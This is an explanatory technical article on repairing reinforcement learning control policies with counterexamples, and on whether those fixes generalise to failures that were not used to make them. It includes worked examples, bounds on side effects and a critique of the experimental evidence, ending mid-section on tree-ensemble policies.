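# Generalisation of refined reinforcement learning policies beyond the counterexamples used to refine them

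## What is a counterexample-refined policy, and what would it mean for the fix to generalise?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a score. Training shifts the program towards behaviour that scores well. The trained program can do very well on average and still fail badly from certain starting points, because rare failures hardly lower the average. Engineers can search for those starting points and then alter the program until it no longer fails from them. The change may not fix failures that nobody found, and it may cause new ones. A fix that works only on the known cases is of little use, since those exact cases will rarely come up again.

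### States, actions, rewards and runs

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an external environment. At each step the environment is in some state. For a simulated lunar lander, the state is its position, speed and tilt. The policy, usually a neural network, maps that state to an action, such as firing an engine, or to probabilities over actions. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. The sequence of states and actions from start to finish is a run (much of the literature says "trajectory"). Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

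$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R$ the reward and $\pi$ the policy. Crashes affect this sum only in proportion to how heavily the designer penalised them and how often they happen.

A policy runs in a closed loop with its environment, so each action influences the states that follow. If a lander tilts too far at one step, it faces a different problem at the next. This makes policies harder to repair than photo classifiers, because changing an action also changes which decisions come later, while changing the label on one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

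### The specification and the robustness value

A policy can maximise reward and still be unsafe, even in a tiny example. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) uses a toy grid with two start squares, (0,0) and (1,0), and a goal at (0,3). From (0,0), the route with the highest reward runs straight along the row. From (1,0), an equally optimal policy runs along the neighbouring row and crosses (1,1), a square with a reward below −1. If the safety requirement forbids such squares, the second run violates it regardless of its total reward.

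A specification states this kind of requirement precisely: what the system must never do, or must always achieve. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, count any violation of it as a failure. A bare yes or no gives a search little to go on, so most methods use a robustness value, which is positive when a run satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it. Its size measures the margin. In collision avoidance, for instance, it can be the closest distance between two aircraft minus the distance required. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, score a run by the lowest value over all its time steps, so one bad moment is enough to fail it. (They count exactly zero as safe.)

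A poorly chosen formula can cause safe behaviour to be classed as a failure. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta give the example of a lander that must keep its angle at −0.5 or above when it is less than 5 metres from the ground. They propose to minimise the sum of (height − 5) and (angle + 0.5), and to treat a negative result as a violation. At height 1 and angle −0.8 the sum is −4.3, and the lander is in violation. But at height 1 and angle 0 the sum is still negative, at −3.5, although the lander is upright. Normalising the two variables, as they do for joint objectives, makes their scales comparable but doesn't fix the problem. Taking the larger of the two terms instead gives −0.3 in the first case and +0.5 in the second, which are the correct signs. The example is only an illustration, but a search that used such a sum would return false counterexamples, and the policy would then be refined to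 correct good landings.

A counterexample is a genuine failure of this kind. Boetius and Leue use the word for the starting state, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta collect whole failing runs, and Baheri (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement*, looks for environment settings under which the policy fails, such as a heavier pole or a stronger motor. Counterexample counts from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

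### Search, refine, search again

The loop starts with a search for failures. The simplest version runs the policy from random starting states and keeps the runs that fail, but most runs are wasted when failures are rare. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta instead use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the robustness values seen so far and next tests the point with the largest expected drop below the lowest of them. Because this method would otherwise converge on a single worst case, they remove the area around each failure from the search space before continuing. With a budget of 200 tests, they found about 174 failing runs on a cart-pole task, in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and about 41 on the lunar lander. Neither number estimates how often the policy fails in use, because the search deliberately targeted failures.

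Refinement then changes the trained policy so that it no longer fails on the counterexamples. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta go back to the states before the violation (finding the decision at fault is a separate problem) and train a small separate policy from there, with a penalty for breaking the specification. They then move the original network towards the small policy's actions, using an update rule that limits the size of each step. In the toy grid, the correction is to go up from (1,0) to (0,0) and then along the safe row. Boetius and Leue treat the task as constrained optimisation, in which the policy must maximise expected reward while running safely from every counterexample on the list. Simulating all those runs at each update takes a lot of computation, so they propose training a second network, a safety critic, to predict the robustness value, and repairing the critic along with the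 policy.

Refinement changes the policy, so the earlier search results may no longer hold and the search must be repeated. Boetius and Leue's version adds any new counterexamples to the old ones, because a policy corrected only on the latest batch could repeat its earlier mistakes. The loop stops when the search finds no counterexamples. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes a variant in which monitors observe the system during operation, flag behaviour that may lead to violations, and turn it into new training data.

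The idea comes from two older methods. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement corrects a simplified model of a program whenever the model yields a misleading counterexample. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis proposes a candidate program and revises it after each failed check. Both methods normally use a proof procedure as the check, but the check on a neural policy is often only a search for counterexamples.

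Refinement can fix every listed counterexample and still make very little progress. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives the example of a model with one parameter, $\theta$, that outputs $\theta - x$ and must never go negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1. Refinement picks the smallest $\theta$ that handles the counterexamples so far, so the correct answer is $\theta = 1$. Suppose the checker returns the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each is genuine, and each time $\theta$ increases just enough to fix it. After any number of rounds, the model passes on every listed case and still fails on more than half of the interval. If the checker had returned the worst violation, $x = 1$, the loop would have finished in one round.

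That sequence is contrived, and Boetius and colleagues saw no practical harm in their experiments on real networks from checkers that return any counterexample they find. They could not determine whether the loop always ends for ordinary neural networks with bounded inputs.

### Four groups of states

Whether a fix generalises depends on the states from which the new policy is tested. The counterexamples used in the refinement are the least informative test, because the procedure continues until the policy passes them. A more informative test uses states from which the old policy failed but which the search did not find, since success there would show that the fix extends beyond the counterexamples. The refinement can also cause new failures from states where the old policy was already safe, because the same network parameters determine the policy's behaviour in those states and in the ones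 that needed fixing.

These groups classify starting states, but the changed policy may also reach states in the middle of a run that the original policy never reached. This doesn't happen in the toy grid, because the corrected run joins a route that the policy already followed safely. A lander that now fires its engine earlier, however, may drift into a combination of height, speed and tilt that it never met in training, where the network's choice of action is close to arbitrary. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses this problem with ReachECO, which derives its repair constraints from an analysis of the future behaviour that each modification would cause, whereas a method that only corrects one action has no such protection.

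### A worked accounting

In a hypothetical example, 300 of 10,000 possible starting states are unsafe under the original policy, and the search finds 60 of them. Refinement fixes all 60 and 180 of the 240 that the search missed, but makes 40 of the 9,700 safe states unsafe.

| Starting states | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples used | 60 unsafe | 60 safe |
| Failures not found | 240 unsafe | 180 safe, 60 unsafe |
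| Already safe | 9,700 safe | 9,660 safe, 40 unsafe |
| All | 300 unsafe (3%) | 100 unsafe (1%) |

The fix works on 100% of the counterexamples and 75% of the unseen failures. It creates new failures at 0.41% of the safe states, but reduces the overall share of unsafe states from 3% to 1%. The table has no row for states that only the changed policy reaches, because no run starts there, but those states may well be why some of the 40 previously safe states now fail.

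A developer gets the 100% figure without extra work, but it is compatible with very different results on the other states. A refinement that memorised the 60 cases and changed nothing else would score 100% and leave 2.4% of states unsafe. One that fixed the 60 cases but none of the other 240, and made 400 safe states unsafe, would also score 100% while more than doubling the unsafe share, to 6.4%.

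Even a low rate of new failures matters, because there are about 32 safe states here for every unsafe one. If the refined policy failed in 240 of the 9,700 safe states, or roughly 2.5%, that would cancel the benefit of the 240 repairs. The percentage of unseen failures fixed is therefore of little use without the rate of new failures.

In practice, nobody has the full table, so testers have to estimate the other rows from held-out states, which were used neither to find counterexamples nor to refine the policy. The 1% is also calculated as if every starting state were equally likely, which is seldom true in real use. Suppose each of the 40 newly broken states comes up ten times as often as any other state. The chance of failure then rises from about 2.9% before refinement to about 4.4% after it. The same fix, with the same counts, makes the system more dangerous under that deployment distribution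 (the probabilities with which states and settings occur in actual use).

### Three strengths of claim

"The policy is now safe" can mean at least three things, and the example makes one of them false.

The weakest claim is that the refined policy fixes the listed counterexamples. Anyone can check this by rerunning them, at least in a deterministic simulator. Even provable repair methods may guarantee little more. According to *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024), existing ones can guarantee safety for the faulty samples or for the faulty linear regions, which are patches of input space where the network behaves as a linear function.

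A statistical claim gives an upper bound on the probability of failure under a stated distribution. In the example, the policy fails with probability at most 1% when all starting states are equally likely. Corso and colleagues define this probability over the disturbances the environment may produce, so the claim requires a model of how likely each disturbance is. It doesn't imply the claim about listed cases, because a policy that still failed on all 60 counterexamples and on 40 other states would meet the same 1% bound.

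The strongest claim is that no state in a specified set leads to failure. Here, that claim is false for the 10,000 states because 100 of them still fail. If it holds, the failure probability is zero under every distribution over that set. Establishing it requires a verifier, a procedure that can prove that no counterexamples exist. Boetius and Leue distinguish this from a falsifier, which reports only real failures but can miss some. Baheri uses Bayesian optimisation to search within the loop and calls for formal verification after the loop ends.

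Corso and colleagues count a system as safe if adequate exploration has found no failure, or if the failure probability is acceptably low. The first criterion depends entirely on what makes exploration adequate. If a search after refinement finds no failures, that supports only the claim about the tested cases, unless we have some account of what the search would have missed.

Even a proof applies only to the specification it was made for. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers controllers that already have a safety certificate and then meet new obstacles. The certificate covers only the original set of forbidden states, so a new obstacle requires repairing the certificate and verifying it again.

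## How does a fix at a few states change the policy at other states?

A fix at a few states can affect behaviour elsewhere in two ways, and either can help or do harm. It changes the network's parameters, which all states share, so the policy's actions at other states can change too. In the closed loop, a changed action also leads to different later states, even if the policy's choices in those states stay the same.

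### Shared parameters

The simplest policy is a lookup table with one entry per state, so overwriting an entry changes the action only in that state. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so changing its weights to fix the action in one state can also change its actions in others.

Let $f_\theta(s)$ be one output of a network with parameters $\theta$, such as the sideways thrust of a lander in state $s$. Suppose the thrust at $s$ is too low by $\delta$. A gradient step with a small step size $\eta$ moves the parameters in the direction that raises this output fastest:

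$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)$$

At any other state $s'$, a first-order expansion gives the resulting change:

$$f_{\theta'}(s') - f_\theta(s') \approx \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s')^\top(\theta'-\theta) = \eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s')^\top\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)$$

The side effect at $s'$ is proportional to the inner product of the gradients of $f_\theta$ at $s$ and $s'$. The change at $s$ is $\eta\,\delta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)\rVert^2$, and dividing the side effect by this change gives the fraction of the correction that reaches $s'$. In a lookup table, each state has its own parameter, so the inner product between different states is zero.

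If a policy's output is a weighted sum of two features, tilt and sideways speed, its gradient with respect to the weights is the feature vector. If the fix raises the output by 0.5 at a state with features (0.8, 0.6), it raises it by 0.48 at (0.6, 0.8), leaves it unchanged at (0.6, −0.8), and lowers it by 0.14 at (−0.8, 0.6). The untested state (0.6, 0.8) therefore gets 96% of the correction, whether the lander was crashing there for the same reason or already landing safely.

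*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) splits the effect of one example's update on another's loss into the inner product of their output gradients and the direction in which each output should move, so the inner product alone doesn't show whether a side effect helps. When the inner product is positive, the update helps both examples if their outputs should move the same way, but helps one and harms the other if they should move in opposite directions. A fix therefore also removes similar failures when the network represents them similarly and they need similar corrections. It can harm a safe state that the network represents like the failing one but that needs a different action.

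If the policy picks the action with the highest score, a fix can also shift the scores slightly at a safe state without changing the action chosen there, as long as no other action's score becomes the highest. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a training method that widens the gap between action scores substantially reduced unintended changes of action.

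Without such measures, the changes can be very large. Schaul and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, which score each action and take the best, on Atari games. A single update on 32 recorded transitions changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners had been that changing it in 10% of states would take 1,000 updates. Replacing the deep network with a linear function of fixed features greatly reduced the effect. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at every update after the score had stopped improving, so most of the changed actions there can't have been failures.

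Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive the same inner product for policies with continuous actions. As a remedy, they penalise changes that each update makes to the outputs on a separate batch of states. In refinement, that batch could hold states where the policy is known to be safe. It would have to exclude states where the policy may have undiscovered failures, because the penalty would also suppress the useful spread of the fix to those states.

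The calculation describes one small step, but refinement takes many, and the gradients change along the way. The effect of a fix on other states also depends on how the network was trained. Bengio and colleagues found that when they trained Atari networks to match fixed targets, an update at one moment of play also improved predictions for roughly ten steps on either side. With Q-learning, which uses the network's own estimates as targets, this benefit was more than an order of magnitude smaller. A fix to a network trained with Q-learning may therefore generalise rather little, even to neighbouring states.

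### Making the side effect exact

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each linear region of such a network is a set of inputs that activate the same units. Changing a weight changes the linear functions the network computes in these regions and moves the boundaries between them, so the first-order calculation is only approximate.

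Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separate these two effects. They make two copies of the network. The first copy decides which units are active, and they never change it. The second computes the output using those decisions, and they repair one layer of its weights. The boundaries now stay put, and the output at any input $x$ is exactly linear in the weight change $\Delta$:

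$$N'(x) = N(x) + J^x\Delta$$

where $J^x$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the repaired weights. A requirement that the output fall in a given range becomes a set of linear inequalities. A linear-programming solver then finds the smallest weight change that satisfies them all, or proves that no change to that layer can.

Their small example has one input and outputs −0.5 at $x=0.5$ and −1 at $x=1.5$. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. The equations are

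$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2, \qquad N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

To meet the first requirement, $\Delta_2$ must be at least 0.6. That change alone would push the second output down to −1.9, much further from its target, so the solver also sets $\Delta_3$ to about 1.13, which brings the output back to −0.2. It makes this correction only because the second input is on the list. For any unlisted input that depends on these weights, the output moves by $J^x\Delta$, with no requirement on the result.

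The method can also repair whole areas of the input space. Within a linear region, a convex requirement on the output holds everywhere if it holds at the corners, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repair the corners. They tested this on a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, repairing ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space. The repair provably fixed all ten slices, along with 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the repair set, and broke none of 5,466 inputs that had been correct. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on the repair examples, fixed slightly more of the unseen counterexamples (5,250) but broke 650 of the correct inputs.

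A gentler form of fine-tuning changed only one layer, penalised large changes and stopped early. When applied to either of the last two layers, it fixed every unseen counterexample and broke under 1% of the correct inputs. However, it did not guarantee correct outputs at the repair points, and it left between 10 and 50 of the sampled ones wrong, whereas the original network had got only 3 wrong.

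### Patches that stay local

The smallest change in the weights isn't necessarily the smallest change in behaviour, because one weight can affect outputs across the whole input space. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, keep the original weights and add a small patch network. Their method, REASSURE, finds the linear region $A$ that contains the faulty input and computes the smallest linear correction $p_A(x)$ that makes the whole region meet the requirement. A support network, which equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it, switches the correction on and off. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls, so the patch has no effect on inputs that break any of the region's boundary conditions by more than $1/\gamma$.

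In the worked example, the output must stay between 0 and 2. On the faulty region it equals $3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The printed correction subtracts $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$, which lowers the output there to 2. But at another corner, (0.2, 0.4), it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, below the permitted range. Subtracting $1.25x_1 - 0.25$ instead works at all four corners and still changes the output by at most 1. The slip doesn't affect the method, which requires the solver to check every corner, but it shows how a correction that fixes a known failure can break a correct output nearby.

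Fu and Li prove that, if the patch is steep enough, regions not touching $A$ keep exactly the same outputs and neighbouring regions that met the requirement still meet it. They show that a sufficient $\gamma$ exists but leave finding one to future work.

One experiment compared REASSURE with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method on a simplified collision-avoidance network. The repair concerned intruders approaching from the left, where the correct advice is "strong right". The experiment checked for side effects in 79 regions of the mirror-image case, where the network already gave the correct advice, "strong left". REASSURE broke none of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, when repairing the first layer, broke 4% to 8% of them when it fixed 10 to 50 faulty regions, and none when it fixed all 87. When it repaired the last layer instead, it broke up to 66%.

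That last figure is hard to reconcile with the zero breakages that Sotoudeh and Thakur reported for a last-layer repair on a similar network. The choice of test may explain part of the difference. A last-layer change that favours "strong right" can raise that action's score in many states at once, and it would do the most damage in the mirror-image case, where the opposite action is correct. A test for side effects should therefore include such states.

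Strictly local repairs generalise poorly to other failures, as Fu and Li's results on handwritten digits show. When they repaired 10, 20, 50 or 100 misclassified images from the test set, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% respectively. The standard test set has 10,000 images, so these gains are what the repaired images alone would produce. The patches fixed the listed failures and did no visible harm, but they fixed essentially nothing else. An image has 784 input dimensions, and another misclassified image is very unlikely to fall in the same linear region as a repaired one. Fine-tuning on 100 images, by contrast, cut accuracy to 81.9%.

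Fu and Li can also attach the patch at a later layer. Inputs that look different may have similar features there, so a single patch could reach undetected failures of the same kind. In exchange they lose the guarantee that the change stays local in the input space. When they fixed 50 images this way in an image classifier, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. (Tree ensembles have a fixed compromise built in, since changing the value at a leaf affects all the states that reach that leaf.)

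### The closed loop

All these repairs start from a list of inputs and correct outputs. For a policy, someone must first work out which decision to correct, and that decision may come long before the violation. For example, a lander that hits the ground too fast may have had no safe action left for the final thirty steps. In that case, the decision to correct is the earlier one not to fire the engine, because changing the actions just before impact would not prevent the crash.

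A correction can spread much further through the closed loop than through the network. If a hundred starting states lead to the same bad decision, correcting that decision changes all hundred runs, even if the policy is a lookup table. The correction can also do harm when the corrected runs enter states the old policy never reached.

Repair methods can take this into account by looking ahead, as ReachECO does when it builds its circuit patches. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a trained policy with a safety controller that takes over when it predicts the policy will lead to an unsafe state. The method uses data from these interventions to repair the policy, and chooses the update by optimising over whole trajectories while staying as close as possible to the original policy.

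### Two bounds on the side effects

How much can a change to the policy alter the overall chance of failure? An answer needs a measure of how far two policies differ in a given state. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others:

$$D(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi'(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s)\right|$$

It is 0 if the policies behave identically in $s$ and 1 if they never choose the same action.

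Suppose $D(s)$ is at most $\alpha$ in every state. Start the old policy $\pi$ and the new policy $\pi'$ from the same state, and give both runs the same random events in the environment. While the runs are in the same state, one can draw the two actions together so that they differ with probability at most $\alpha$. If the actions agree, the next states agree too. The chance that the runs have separated within $T$ steps is therefore at most $1-(1-\alpha)^T$. If they haven't separated, either both have failed or neither has. Hence

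$$\left|P_{\pi'}(\text{fail}) - P_{\pi}(\text{fail})\right| \le 1-(1-\alpha)^T \le T\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the simple bound is 0.2 and the sharper one about 0.18. A policy that failed in 1% of runs could now fail in about 19% of them, although it behaves almost exactly as before in each state. A rise of about 18 percentage points would occur, for example, on a 200-step walk along a cliff edge if the old policy never steps off and the new one does so with probability 0.001 at each step. To keep the change below a tenth of a percentage point over 200 steps, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.000005.

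Many deployed policies are deterministic and always take the same action in a given state. The first bound is then useless, because $D(s)$ equals 1 wherever the action changes. But the same pairing of runs gives a better one. Let $C$ be the set of states in which the new policy's action differs from the old one's. The two runs are identical until they first enter $C$, so

$$\left|P_{\pi'}(\text{fail}) - P_{\pi}(\text{fail})\right| \le P_{\pi}(\text{the run enters } C \text{ within } T \text{ steps})$$

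The size of $C$ doesn't appear in the bound. A patch can affect every run even if it covers a tiny part of the state space, or no runs even if it covers a third of it, depending on where the runs go. The right-hand side depends only on the old policy, so an engineer can estimate it before running the new policy by counting the logged runs that contain an altered state. If 12 of 1,000 representative runs do, the failure rate will change by at most about 1.2 percentage points, subject to sampling error.

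Both bounds require the environment and the distribution of starting states to stay the same. They limit improvement exactly as much as harm.

### Locality limits repair as well as harm

We can learn more from the second argument by separating the runs that used to fail from those that used to be safe. A run that never enters the altered region ends exactly as before, so a new failure can only come from a safe run that enters the region, and a repair can only come from a failing run that enters it.

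In the earlier example, 300 of the 10,000 starting states are unsafe. Suppose the simulator is deterministic and a local patch changes a region entered by the runs from all 60 known counterexamples, 30 of the other 240 failing runs, and 5 safe runs. The patch can repair at most 90 failures and cause at most 5 new ones. The other 210 failures will remain. A broader change that alters states on 280 failing runs and 900 safe runs could repair up to 280 failures and cause up to 900 new ones.

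A strictly local fix leaves the policy unchanged at other states, which limits harm but also means it can't repair failures that happen there. The best place for a change is a state that many failing runs and few safe runs pass through. Correcting the policy earlier in the run may catch more failures, but it also puts more safe runs at risk, because safe and failing runs often haven't diverged by then.

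Fine-tuning a whole network gives no such assurance by default. If it changes even a few percent of actions, spread across the state space, nearly every long run will include a changed action, and the second bound will rise towards 1. The refined policy may still be safe, as the harmless changes in Pong show, but the bound can't rule out danger, so somebody has to test the new policy from states where the old one was safe.

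### Why clipping in PPO does not enforce such a bound

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, appears to offer a ready-made limit on $\alpha$. For each recorded action it computes the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

and an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. Training raises the probability of good actions and lowers that of bad ones. Once the ratio for a good action exceeds $1+\epsilon$, or the ratio for a bad action drops below $1-\epsilon$, the algorithm clips that sample's contribution and it no longer affects the gradient. A common setting is $\epsilon = 0.2$.

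Clipping removes one sample's gradient but leaves those of the other samples, which change the same parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that a ratio already outside the range moves further out whenever the inner product of its gradient and the overall gradient, introduced at the start of this section, has the wrong sign. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. On almost all tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the intended limit was 1.2.

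The ratio also measures the change in probability only for the action that the policy took. Suppose the old probabilities of three actions are 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and the new ones are 0.1, 0 and 0.9. If the policy took the first action, the ratio is 1 and does not trigger clipping, although the total variation is 0.9. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ratio as a noisy single-sample estimate of total variation. It gives the example of an action whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is about 0.81, just inside the permitted range, although 0.19 of the probability has moved to other actions.

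*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that the limit would bound the total variation if it held for every action. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, that bound is 0.1 per state, so over 200 steps $T\alpha$ is 20, which is useless as a bound on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit would also have to hold in every state, but PPO computes ratios only for states in the current data. Tang and Berseth identify unintended changes in other states as one way PPO leaves its intended range. PPO also always compares the new policy with the one that collected the latest data, so the policy can drift far from the original over many rounds of refinement.

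Wang and colleagues improve on this by pushing ratios back once the policy has moved too far, and Qi and colleagues do so by replacing the ratio test with a direct estimate of the divergence. Both methods control individual updates better, but neither measures the total distance between the original policy and the final one.

That distance can be measured after refinement. The argument for the first bound also works with the differences in the states actually visited in place of the worst case:

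$$\left|P_{\pi'}(\text{fail}) - P_{\pi}(\text{fail})\right| \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D(s_t)\right]$$

An engineer can run the original policy many times, compute $D(s_t)$ at each step from the two networks' outputs, add these values over each run, and average the sums. This requires no assumptions about how the training algorithm behaved. If the average is 0.003, refinement has changed the failure rate by at most about 0.3 percentage points, apart from sampling error. If the average is above 1, it places no limit on the change.

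## Do fixes reach failures that were not used to make them?

The bounds above limit how much a fix can change the overall failure rate, but they don't measure how many unseen failures it removes. Measuring that requires running the refined policy from held-out states, which few researchers have done. The best test so far used tree-based policies for planning tasks, and the fixes removed nearly all the unseen failures on most of the tasks. The experiments on neural control policies also suggest that fixes remove unseen failures, but their only check was to repeat the search that had found the counterexamples.

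### Refining neural control policies

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta take their corrections from a small sub-policy, which they train from the states before each violation. They add the run's robustness value, multiplied by a weight, to the sub-policy's reward, so a worse violation costs it more. (*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* gets its corrections differently, by using fuzz testing to find demonstrations of safe behaviour.)

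The sub-policy could simply take over whenever the original is about to fail. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta decided against this, because an override never teaches the original policy a more rewarding way round the danger. They change the original network instead, with a modified version of PPO that replaces the usual ratio with

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_c(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the network they are refining and $\pi_c$ is the sub-policy. They keep only those actions of the sub-policy that lead to safe runs, and set the advantage to 1, so the update makes each of these actions more likely.

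With the new denominator, the clipping rule as printed limits how far the policy can overshoot the sub-policy but no longer limits how far it can move from where it started. Suppose the sub-policy gives an action probability 0.8 and the original policy gives it 0.05. The ratio is then about 0.06, and with the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$ the clipping has no effect until training raises the original policy's probability to 0.96. The change probably stays small because the update uses only the failing runs and is short, with 20,000 training steps on three tasks and 80,000 on the fourth, compared with 900,000 or more to train a policy from scratch.

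The toy grid is a small example of how such an update spreads. *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) lists the weights of a small network before and after the fix at square (1,0). The network takes a square's row and column numbers as its two inputs. Three of the four first-layer weights on the row number changed by nearly 0.06, while the weights on the column number changed by less than 0.001. This is expected, because the column number at (1,0) is zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. But the new row weights also apply at (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3), which the corrected run never visits.

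The main experiment compared the refined policy with three others trained from scratch. The first was penalised for violations but was not trained in the altered settings. The second was trained only on the counterexamples, with the penalty, and the third on both the original data and the counterexamples. The table shows how many failures the search found in each policy with a budget of 200 tests. The figures for the original policy are averages over 20 searches.

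| Task | Original | Penalty only | Counterexamples only | Original data and counterexamples | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 174 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| BipedalWalker | 41 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| LunarLander | 41 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The policy trained on counterexamples alone is the most useful comparison, because it is also the sub-policy that supplies the corrections. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot, it failed in 145 tests, more than three times as many as the original policy. It had learned what to do on the failing runs but not the rest of the task. The refined policy copied it only on those runs and otherwise kept the original's behaviour, and the search found no failures in the refined policy. Counterexamples contain very little information about how to act anywhere else, so a refinement relies heavily on what the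 original policy already does well.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that 200 further tests found no counterexamples in the refined policy, but their table lists 89 for Pendulum. The same row also lists 89 for the penalty-only policy, so the refined policy's figure may be a copying error. If it is correct, refinement achieved nothing on that task. Rerunning their published code could settle the matter, but until then I would count three successes here, not four.

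None of these tests used held-out states. The final check was the same kind of search over the same ranges of settings. But the settings are continuous, so a new search will almost never test the old counterexamples again. In the supplement, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta report that plain random search found about 124 failures per 200 tests on the original cart-pole policy. If refinement had fixed only the known failing runs, failures would have stayed about as common, and the second search could hardly have missed them. The cart-pole fix must therefore also have prevented failures that were not used to make it.

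The argument is weaker for LunarLander, where random search found only about 2 failures in 200 tests. How much the zero count means there depends on whether the second search was as good at finding failures in the new policy as the first was in the old one.

To measure how much each policy had changed, the paper compares the states visited before and after refinement on 1,000 random runs, together with the failing runs and their corrected versions. It reports the average distance between the states but not how many of the random runs broke the specification. That count would have been a better test, because it would have given an actual held-out result.

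### Several agents and unfixable failures

*Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) extends the method to teams of agents that share one network. Correcting one agent also changes the policy of all the others, so the extended method no longer treats every action of the sub-policy as good. It updates the network only when a second network, trained on both reward and safety, estimates that the action is an improvement.

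The refinement also has two stages. The first looks for a safe route to the goal. When a failing run has no such route, the second stage drops the goal and trains the agents to stay somewhere safe. In one corrected run, two walking robots that were supposed to carry a package forward stood still and balanced it instead.

| Task | Failing runs found | Left after first stage | Left after second stage |
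|---|---|---|---|
| Two walkers carrying a package | 156 | 8 | 0 |
| Platoon of three cars | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| Robotic ant, with legs as separate agents | 185 | 32 | 10 |

These counts cover the runs used for the refinement, so they show only that the fix worked on the counterexamples used to make it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues then searched again with 200 tests, and every robustness value they plotted for the walkers was positive. As in the 2021 experiment, they did not use a separate set of test states.

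The ten failures that remained on the ant all start from irrecoverable states, where no action can prevent the violation. A held-out test can also contain such states, and counting them understates how well a fix works. Suppose 20 of the 240 undiscovered failures in the earlier example were irrecoverable. A fix that removed 180 failures would then have removed 75% of all the undiscovered failures, but 82% of those that any policy could avoid.

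### Tree-based policies and 10,000 held-out states

In the workshop manuscript *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues did keep their test states separate. Their policies choose actions with an ensemble of 20 decision trees. Each tree checks up to five conditions on the state, such as whether the speed is below 7, to reach a leaf that holds a score for every action. The policy adds up the trees' scores for each action and takes the action with the highest total. They trained the trees to imitate existing neural policies, so their results apply to neural networks only by analogy.

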